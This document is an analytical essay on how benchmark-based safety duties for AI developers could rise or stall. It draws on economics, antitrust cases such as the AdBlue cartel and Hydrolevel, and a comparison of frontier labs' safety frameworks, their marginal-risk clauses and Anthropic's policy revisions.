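The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs if the change raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a new safeguard adds $1 to Birch's cost of answering a thousand requests and $4 to its rivals'. If the market price rises by $3, Birch earns $2 more on every thousand requests it sells. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss, as it would in a price war. The strategy fails if customers won't pay more and the price rises by less than $1.

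Birch may already have paid for the safeguard. If so, a higher duty costs it almost nothing, and it no longer loses customers to firms that saved money by going without it.

The strength of this incentive depends on Birch's weight in the formula. If everyone must match the best performer, each point Birch gains raises the standard its rivals must meet by one point. Under the median rule, nothing Birch does while it is at the top affects that standard. A rule based on the best performers can thus give the leader a commercial reason to improve, although it may also tempt the leader to hide an improvement.

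For example, the chemical company DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and for years it opposed limits on them. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the following year. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that DuPont expected to profit because the substitutes would sell at higher prices and it was well placed to develop them. The United States had also banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, so an international agreement would restrict foreign producers that had escaped that ban.

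In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the negotiations, Edward Parson is sceptical of explanations that rest on DuPont having a secret lead in substitutes. DuPont had largely shelved its research on them in the early 1980s, which a company planning to make them compulsory would be unlikely to do. By 1986 the scientific evidence was also stronger, and American producers faced the prospect of strict limits at home that wouldn't bind their foreign competitors. That last reason still concerns rivals' costs, but it suggests DuPont may have wanted to avoid a disadvantage more than to gain an advantage.

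The ozone layer benefited whatever the motive, so a regulator shouldn't reject a higher standard just because the leader has a selfish reason to support it. But the regulator should check what the standard achieves, because Birch would gain just as much from a rule that made everyone write a useless 500-page report, if Birch had already written one. The regulator should therefore score a safeguard by how many attacks it stops and ignore how much the firm spent on it.

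### When the group has five to fifteen firms

The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter had about 5 to 15 providers in mind. A rule based on the best 12% makes little sense for a group that small, since 12% of even 15 firms is fewer than two. For industries with fewer than 30 plants, the Clean Air Act instead uses the average of the best five.

That rule would average all five developers, including Elm, and set a duty of 64. Recalculation would then raise the duty to 73.4 and then to about 80. It would climb faster than under either of the stricter rules because it starts so far behind Birch and Cedar, but it would never catch up. If only the leader keeps improving, a duty based on the average of the top k firms ends up k − 1 rounds of improvement behind the leader. That gap is 5 points for the top two firms and 20 for all five.

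In a small group, the standard can also fall when one firm leaves. If Birch left the European market, the duty to match the best would fall from 90 to 80, the top-two average from 85 to 70, and the median from 60 to 55. The remaining firms could then legally weaken their safeguards. A simple fix is to add a rule that the duty may never fall unless the regulator finds that the old level was a mistake.

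Measurement errors also matter more when the benchmark follows a single leader. If Birch deserves 84 but scored 90 because the testers made mistakes, the duty to match the best is 6 points too high for everyone. The top-two rule would halve that error, and an average of 12 plants would reduce it to half a point. A regulator that wants to follow a single leader should repeat the test before making the result binding.

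The exceptions that made the older schemes workable could make the rule ineffective here. Top Runner's committees can disregard a leader whose protected design nobody else can use. If a regulator disregarded Birch's result because its filter is secret, Cedar's 80 would become the best result. Judge Williams's narrower categories are even riskier. One developer publishes its weights, another sells only to businesses, and a third is a start-up, so each can argue that it belongs in its own category, where it would be the best performer however bad its safeguards were.

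One advantage of a small group is that the regulator can test every member. EPA had to estimate the performance of more than a thousand chrome-plating plants from a sample, and it revised its estimate when it got a better sample. With enough staff, the EU's AI Office could run the same attacks on every provider's model in a few weeks instead of relying on the providers' own figures.

It could also count results from outside the group, since the Code's "state of the art" includes research. In the formula, a university method that scored 100 would add a sixth score that no developer controls. The Code doesn't specify how much weight that score should have relative to the results of firms that run their safeguards for millions of customers, so the AI Office would have to decide.

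## Why might leading firms keep the benchmark low?

A duty based on the best performers rises only if a firm near the top keeps improving and the regulator can see the improvement. In the five-firm example, Birch kept improving, and it had a commercial reason to, because a higher duty hurt its rivals. A real leader might instead hold back to keep its own duty low, or agree with its rivals that nobody will do better. It might influence the people who write the standard, or keep its best methods secret. Even without bad faith, it might stop looking for better methods.

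### The ratchet effect

Factory managers in planned economies earned a bigger reward for beating this year's target, but they knew the planners would then raise next year's. Economists call the resulting temptation to underperform the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes basing future targets partly on current performance as "an almost universal feature of economic planning".

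A two-year version shows when a developer would hold back. Suppose Birch exceeds this year's duty by x points, and each point above the duty brings in extra business worth b = $2 million a year. Running the safeguards costs $0.1x² million a year, so each point costs more than the one before. Each point Birch scores above this year's duty raises next year's duty by λ points. Birch values a dollar earned next year at δ = $0.90 today.

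If Birch ignored next year, it would keep adding points until one more cost $2 million, which happens at x = 10. But each point also raises next year's duty by λ, which takes λ × b off next year's reward. Birch therefore stops when the cost of another point equals what is left of the benefit:

0.2x = b(1 − δλ)

If the other firms do no more than comply, λ is simply the weight that the rule gives to the leader's score.

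| Rule | λ | Points above the duty in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the top two | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Average of all five | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| Match the median | 0 | 10 |

Under "match the best", Birch could score 10 points and earn $10 million in the first year. In the second year the duty would also be 10, so Birch would have $10 million of costs and no extra business. If it scored only 1 point in the first year, it would earn $1.9 million that year and $8 million the next. Because this rule ties the duty most closely to the leader, it gives the leader the strongest reason to hide what it can do.

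The gain from burdening rivals works in the opposite direction. If each point added to the duty earns Birch r by raising its rivals' costs, the condition becomes 0.2x = b − δλ(b − r). Birch holds back if r is smaller than b, because it loses more by giving up its lead than it gains from its rivals' higher costs. If r is larger than b, it goes past 10 points. A regulator can't easily tell which case applies to a particular firm.

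A regulator could remove the temptation to hold back by promising not to use this year's results to raise the standard, but it would want to break that promise as soon as it saw a good result. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied planners who can't commit themselves and who know less than the firms about what the firms can do. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, found that in this setting no first-year scheme can fully distinguish firms by ability. An able firm can pass for a mediocre one, so the regulator may see similar scores from Alder and Birch and conclude that nothing better exists.

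Several things weaken the effect. With more firms in an average, each has less influence on its own target. If Birch's duty depends only on other firms' results, its λ is zero, although rivals who have to catch up with Birch will still reduce its lead. Competition can also weaken the effect. In an experiment on pay and output requirements, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*) observed strong ratchet effects that almost disappeared once they introduced labour-market competition. That result may not carry over to regulation, because a developer that dislikes its target can't move to a rival regulator without leaving the market. Competition for customers could still help, because if customers lost this year never come back, this year's lead is worth more than next year's. With δ at 0.5 instead of 0.9, Birch would score 5 points under "match the best" instead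 of 1.

AI development has most of the conditions for a ratchet: few firms, a regulator that knows less than they do, and a Code that requires signatories to keep up with improvements. But so far no regulator turns good results into harder targets. The AI Office has not ruled on what the state of the art requires, so λ is probably close to zero. No developer is known to have withheld a safeguard to avoid harder targets, though such a case would be hard to find. Ratchet effects are hard to establish even with years of data on managers' targets. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that tests in earlier studies could find an effect where there was none.

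### Agreements not to do better

Competition gives a firm a reason to show its best work, but rivals can remove that reason by agreeing that none of them will. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls for cars and in buying the related patents. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* points out that the government had itself encouraged the carmakers to work together on these devices. The department alleged that they had used this cooperation to delay the devices, starting as early as 1953.

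Nobody proved this in court. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the parties then negotiated a settlement. A federal court in California approved the settlement in October 1969 over the objections of states, counties and cities, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, 1970). Many of these governments wanted the companies to admit liability, which would have helped the governments' own claims for damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms.

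According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement banned the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The ban on a united front matters for moving standards because the standard won't rise if a regulator learns what is feasible mainly from the firms and they all say that nothing better can be done. It remains unclear how long the carmakers delayed cleaner cars. In a later damages case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay wasn't at issue.

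The European Commission's case against German carmakers rests on firmer facts, because the companies settled and accepted its account. Many diesel cars spray a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Using more fluid can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. According to the Commission's official summary of its decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), Daimler, Volkswagen and BMW agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres, which meant 8 to 10 litres for most manufacturers. Smaller tanks saved weight and space, so the companies had ordinary engineering reasons to want them.

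But the companies also knew that their cars could clean exhaust better than the law required in some real driving conditions if they used more fluid. They signalled to one another that they wouldn't aim to exceed the legal standards, and exchanged figures on tank sizes and fluid consumption. The contacts continued until October 2014. The Commission fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

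The agreement would have been unlawful even if every car had met the emissions limit, because the EU treaty forbids competitors to agree on limiting technical development, and that includes agreeing not to sell cars cleaner than the law requires. The Commission, quoted by DieselNet, said the companies had "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct" on cleaning emissions beyond the legal requirements, so each could save on AdBlue without worrying that a rival would advertise a cleaner diesel.

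The Commission treated the agreement as harmful by its nature, so it didn't have to show that any car was dirtier as a result. The companies never introduced uniform tanks, and their actual tanks stayed much larger than the sizes they had discussed. BMW Group stresses this in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* and suggests that its offence was "excessive transparency". The Commission cut all the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

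The carmakers' agreement couldn't change the emissions limit, which was a fixed standard. If the law had required every car to match the cleanest one on sale, the same agreement would have held down the legal minimum too.

Because there are so few AI developers, they could reach such an agreement more easily than firms in most industries, but no authority has accused them of agreeing to keep safeguards weak. In the one prominent lawsuit, four consumers allege almost the opposite, that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI development. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Developers can also copy each other's weaker safeguards without any agreement, which competition law generally allows. Marginal-risk clauses give some developers a written basis for doing so.

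### Which safety agreements are lawful

Rivals can also cooperate in ways that raise a standard. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, lists parts of the carmakers' cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The companies had jointly written minimum quality requirements for parts, but each remained free to demand more. They had standardised the AdBlue filler neck so that drivers could use any pump or bottle. They had also prepared a common position on future emissions laws, which was acceptable if they used it only to influence legislation and not to coordinate what they sold. (On that last subject, the American smog settlement was stricter.)

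By the same reasoning, AI developers in Europe could probably lawfully agree that each will run at least a certain test for biological risk, but they could not agree that none will run a better one. The distinction between a shared minimum and a shared maximum makes sense for safeguards against epidemics as well as for the parts and fluids that the letter concerned, though the letter isn't a formal decision.

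American law is less clear. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, under the "rule of reason", but they automatically condemn some agreements, including most agreements between competitors to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause in AI development could fall into this group. Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. When a society of engineers banned competitive bidding in the 1970s, it argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

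Felstead applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer would pause if its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and others would pause work on similar models. There is little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. A formal agreement is riskiest, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. Verification and penalties for leaving would make the pause effective, but they would also help prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

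Fear of lawsuits seems to discourage less ambitious cooperation as well. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members have been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The article calls antitrust fears a central obstacle, though it acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries also hinder cooperation, and its authors' institute helped develop the bill it recommends. No start-ups belong to the Forum, so the firms with the fewest safety staff may miss what it shares.

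American companies also have less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines in late 2024. Those guidelines had described some "safety zones" for businesses. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in early 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026).

The bill that Just Security supports, introduced in July 2026, would protect developers that share information about certain security risks or jointly delay a model because of them. A developer would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to make the risks worse.

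Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves developers more room to coordinate than this debate suggests.

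The argument for cooperation is that a developer that delays a model by a month to test it better loses customers to a rival that doesn't. If both delay, neither loses customers to the other, and both models are better tested. This is a good reason to let developers share information about attacks and agree on minimum tests, but a weaker reason to let them settle among themselves how much testing is enough. Under the EU Code, best practice is what providers accept as best, so a minimum that all of them endorse could easily become the most that anyone expects of them.

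### Influence over the written standard

A firm that can't stop its rivals from improving may still be able to influence the standard that products are judged against. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers, which most US states had made law by the 1970s. The code required boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that included a time delay.

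A McDonnell & Miller vice-president sat on the subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman planned a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay complied. The society forwarded the letter to the chairman, who wrote the answer himself and suggested that a delay could be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the answer against Hydrolevel. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even though the men were volunteers and the society had gained nothing. The court reasoned that the threat of liability would encourage standards bodies to supervise the people who act in their name.

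*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt. In 1980 the association was to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 new members, paid for them to attend, and told them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel pipe makers hadn't broken the association's rules, and they argued that they were only trying to influence governments, which American antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose members included firms with a financial interest in the outcome.

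The defendants in both cases claimed to be protecting the public, but the courts could condemn how the companies had used the procedure without deciding which product was safer. This is helpful for AI because judges would struggle to say which of two tests for biological risk is better, but they could recognise that the author of a supposedly neutral opinion worked for the company that benefited from it.

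European standards bodies are writing the technical standards for high-risk AI systems. The largest developers can afford to send experts to meetings for years, while a university laboratory usually can't. This gives large developers an opportunity for undue influence, but no court has found that an AI developer has used it as McDonnell & Miller did. The EU Code had too many participants for one company to control the drafting easily. Its definition of best practice is easier to influence because only providers' opinions count, so nobody has to pack a meeting with supporters. Developers may also lobby legislators directly for a weak standard, which *Allied Tube* doesn't prohibit.

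### Secrecy

A safeguard can't become the benchmark if nobody outside the company knows it exists. Birch might keep its filter secret to stay ahead commercially, but it also has a legitimate security reason, since attackers who know how a filter works can practise against a copy until they find a way past it.

Suppose attacks now succeed 3% of the time against Birch's model and 30% of the time against Alder's. If Birch published the design of its filter, Alder would adopt it, but attackers would also learn from it, and attacks on either model would succeed 8% of the time. Because attackers can choose the weaker model, their best chance of success would fall from 30% to 8%. The public would be safer, but Birch's model would be less safe than before, and Birch would lose its lead. Birch is therefore likely to disclose less than would be best for everyone.

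Publishing only the result avoids part of the problem. If Birch reports that its filter stops 97 of 100 attacks in a named test, a regulator can ask other developers why theirs stop only 70. But Alder still has to invent its own filter, and if the test results for every model are public, attackers will know to attack Alder's model first. Birch could instead show Alder the design in confidence, but its lawyers might hesitate because the smog settlement banned carmakers from sharing this kind of confidential information about pollution controls.

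Signatories of the EU Code report to the AI Office. They must also publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. The AI Office may therefore know about Birch's filter long before Alder does. If the Office then required Alder to match the filter without warning, Alder could fairly object that it had no way of knowing the filter existed.

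### When custom becomes the reason

The benchmark can stay where it is even when no firm is hiding anything, because firms copy one another. Suppose Alder compares several tests for biological risk and chooses a written exam. Birch adopts the exam because Alder uses it, and four other developers follow because it now looks standard. An official who surveys the industry will find six developers that consider the exam best, though only Alder has compared it with other tests. The exam could still count as best practice under the Code.

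Once a test becomes customary, replacing it is risky for the person who signs off on testing. If the new test misses a danger, that person has to explain why the company abandoned the usual one, whereas a danger missed by the usual test was missed by everyone. Changing the test also makes it harder to compare a new model with older ones. This reasoning is sensible for each company, but if all of them follow it, nobody finds out whether the usual test still works.

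Hand's warning about trades that lag behind applies here, and the English noise cases show how long the lag can last. Officials prolonged the lag in those cases by publishing the 90-decibel limit and leaving it in place.

Industry practices for AI safeguards are only a few years old, and models improve so quickly that tests soon become useless. Once every model scores nearly full marks on a test, it can no longer show which model is more dangerous, and developers have to replace it. Safeguards can become outdated less visibly. A filter that blocks every attack in last year's test may look perfect because nobody has tried this year's attacks. The Code's yearly review of frameworks means that somebody has to ask whether better methods exist, but a company that asks only its competitors may find that they all still use the outdated test.

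## What do AI developers' own policies and practices show so far?

A developer can begin to learn what its competitors do by reading their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of them for SaferAI, a research organisation. The companies' promises differ so much that a duty to follow "best practice" could be lenient or strict, depending on how a regulator compares them.

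### Twelve frameworks and one yardstick

The researchers used 65 criteria, such as whether a company states how much risk it will accept, whether outsiders check its safeguards, and who can stop a release. They took the criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the company doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means it describes a structured approach with important gaps. A promise that "we will" do something scores higher than a statement that "we may consider" it. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them.

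Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. They call this score the peer ceiling.

| Part of risk management | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
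| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The ceiling is higher than any company's score because different companies lead on different points. Suppose Alder scores 80 for security and 20 for testing, while Birch scores 30 and 70. Both average 50, but a company that matched Alder on security and Birch on testing would average 75.

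On these figures, a duty to follow ordinary practice would require 18%, a duty to match the best company 34%, and a duty to match the best commitment on every point 54%. A regulator that sets the duty point by point can therefore require much more than any company now promises, even though at least one company has already promised each part. A developer could fairly reply that nobody has tried to follow all these practices together.

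The EU Code defines best practice as what providers accept as best, so the highest score on a criterion can be hard to treat as best practice. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for having a committee of senior managers that governs AI risk. No other company scored above 25%, and most scored zero, so it would be difficult to show that they accept such a committee as best. The committee might still qualify as state of the art, which includes the forefront of governance. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from outside the five companies that the researchers count as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). If only the makers of the most advanced models count, some of those top-scoring commitments would be excluded.

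Copying also has limits. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed. The figure in the Alder and Birch example, 3 successes in 100 attacks, is more precise than anything these companies had promised. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be weak because companies haven't adopted existing practices, since banks and airlines have had risk committees for decades, while risk analysis may be weak because good methods have yet to be invented. A standard based on what peers do can help spread existing practices. Where nobody has a good method, it would only lead companies to copy a poor one, so the law would need a benchmark that includes research or demands more than any firm achieves.

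The scores rate written policies, and a company can do more or less than it writes. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. The study also gives credit for having a process even if the process is bad, so a company could score well for defining a threshold of dangerous capability even if it set that threshold far too high.

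Several of the researchers had also written the earlier paper from which they took the criteria, and they disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Other raters reach different results. The website AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI puts Meta ahead, 21% to 20%, because it looks only at written commitments and Meta's were more explicit. A regulator could use the study to find candidates for best practice, but would then have to check whether the companies follow these practices and whether the practices work.

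### Promises that became weaker

Two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, and both weakened some of their promises.

In February 2025, xAI committed in a draft policy to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, from August, says only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of what it publishes. The draft also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately, whereas the final version says it may do so. The final version omits the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

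Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three councils that reviewed safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It says the company may update its argument for a model's safety if it considers this necessary, whereas version 2.0 said it will.

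OpenAI had made a similar change earlier. The first version of its framework included a commitment to have a team look for new kinds of risk, but OpenAI had dropped it by 2025. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for looking for unknown risks before release.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may have found that an old promise was badly designed, or may have simplified the document and kept the practice. But xAI and Google DeepMind didn't clearly justify their changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they improved their frameworks or weakened them. California's SB 53 now requires a justification for such changes, but it doesn't have to be a good one. A framework without numbers is also much harder to breach.

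### Clauses that look at competitors

Google DeepMind also added a marginal-risk clause to version 3.0 of its framework. Such a clause lets a developer relax its safeguards or release a riskier model because competitors' models already pose a similar risk. This reasoning is sound for one company but dangerous when several companies follow it.

Suppose three developers sell models that could help someone start an epidemic. The chance of an epidemic is 1 in 1,000 a year while all three have good filters. One developer drops its filter, attackers switch to its model, and the chance rises to 10 in 1,000. If the other two then drop theirs, it rises only to 11 in 1,000, because attackers could already use the first model. Each of the two can truthfully say its own filter was preventing very little. But the chance of an epidemic is now eleven times what it was when all three had good filters, and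 no company can reduce it much by acting alone.

The four best-known clauses, as they stood in 2025, work differently.

| Framework | When competitors matter | Effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Another developer has dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act |
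| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | A model adds little to the risk from competitors' models | This can help justify release | The framework gives no method for weighing it |
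| Meta (February 2025) | Other models already make the same harm possible | Meta's model doesn't reach the threshold for action | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote exceptions, which someone has to invoke. Meta built the comparison with competitors into its threshold, which a model meets only if it "would uniquely enable" a particular harm. If a competitor's model already enables that harm, Meta's model doesn't meet the threshold, so Meta has no exception to invoke and nothing to announce. OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the four, but the last one only requires its safeguards to be more protective than the careless competitor's. If that competitor has no filter, even a poor one would satisfy this condition.

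Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lower standards across the industry, since each company that weakens its safeguards also lowers the baseline for the rest. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's opposite concern that fixed thresholds would put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so any of the 2025 texts may have changed.

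### From an emergency exception to a general principle

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic firmly promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic envisaged loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

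The second series of versions began in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But the exception, which had once required a rogue state, was broader and now required only a competitor with dangerous models and weaker safeguards. The justification was that Anthropic itself would add little to the risk.

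Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others do. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever happens from a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in early December, keeps this structure. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

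Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons when it announced version 3.0. First, tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had appeared. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND study of how to protect model weights had found that stopping the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

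The example of the three filters supports Anthropic's main argument, because one careful company achieves little once another is careless. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", and reports that the safeguards it had needed so far were feasible at reasonable cost. Its experience therefore doesn't show that acting alone fails. The argument rests on a forecast about more dangerous models, and the company gave up its promise before the forecast came true. If every developer does the same, nobody is left to pause first. However, a promise the company expected to break under pressure would have misled anyone who relied on it.

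Stelling and colleagues did not lower Anthropic's score for the change, since they had assessed version 2.2, and they credit the company with explaining its reasons in public. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises some of the company's costly decisions and considers its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. In his view, a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the danger requires, which is also the basic objection to any standard based only on what peers do.

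### What Anthropic promises about competitors

An appendix to version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on other companies. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

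If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can. Because the condition covers all such competitors, the least careful one can release every other company from a commitment like this. In the earlier example of five developers, the safeguards of Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Alder and Elm scored 90, 80, 60, 50 and 40. Suppose Alder had made this promise, and a score of 60 was enough for a strong argument. Birch, Cedar and Dogwood would pass, but Elm wouldn't, so Alder wouldn't have to delay. The appendix also requires no delay in the most likely situation, between a clear lead and universal caution, where several companies are close together and some of them are careless.

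The third commitment, "general upleveling", applies to any model. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match or exceed a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and that Anthropic could introduce it at a similar or lower cost. The company won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic's commitment is close to a private moving standard. The benchmark is the best safeguard of its kind at any competitor, and Anthropic takes cost into account and decides whether the benchmark has moved. The commitment also avoids the ratchet effect, because Anthropic's target depends on other companies' results.

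Secrecy could easily defeat this commitment, however. If Alder had made the promise and Birch kept its filter's design secret, Alder might know that the filter worked but not what it would cost to build. The cost test is also odd because it ignores how much harm a safeguard would prevent. Suppose Birch built its filter for $5 million because it had the right engineers, and Alder would have to spend $15 million. Alder's cost isn't comparable to Birch's, so the commitment doesn't apply, even if the filter would prevent $100 million of expected harm. Hand's formula would compare Alder's $15 million with the expected harm, regardless of what Birch paid.

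Version 3.4 does set a minimum that doesn't depend on competitors. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Classifiers are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic adds that the details may change but the protection will stay at least as strong.

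The policy also sets disclosure and approval requirements for marginal-risk arguments. When Anthropic relies partly on such an argument and the risk from the industry as a whole is high, its published risk report must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, state the benefits of going ahead, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

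It is less clear who could enforce the promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Outside reviewers check each year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as California's SB 53 in other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025. If only that document counts as its framework in California, breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't violate its duty to follow its own framework, although the state's ban on misleading statements might still apply.

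### What the AI Office thinks of these clauses

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office told the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026 that they could invoke marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards for evidence and procedure. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives the same account.

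The Office accepted that a framework can include such clauses. It would have had trouble rejecting every comparison with competitors, since the Code lets a signatory leave a model's weights unprotected if a better model is free to download. But some clauses fit the Office's conditions better than others. Meta's 2025 threshold applies the comparison to every model, not just in exceptional cases. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 has no stated method for the comparison. OpenAI's four conditions and Anthropic's approval by two boards look more like the procedural safeguards that the Office had in mind.

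The evidence condition may be harder to meet. A developer can attack a competitor's public model and count how often it gives dangerous answers, but it can't easily find out how well the competitor protects its weights or how quickly the competitor closes suspicious users' accounts. If it relied only on the number of successful attacks, it might conclude that the competitor was careless when the competitor was stopping most of the harm in other ways.

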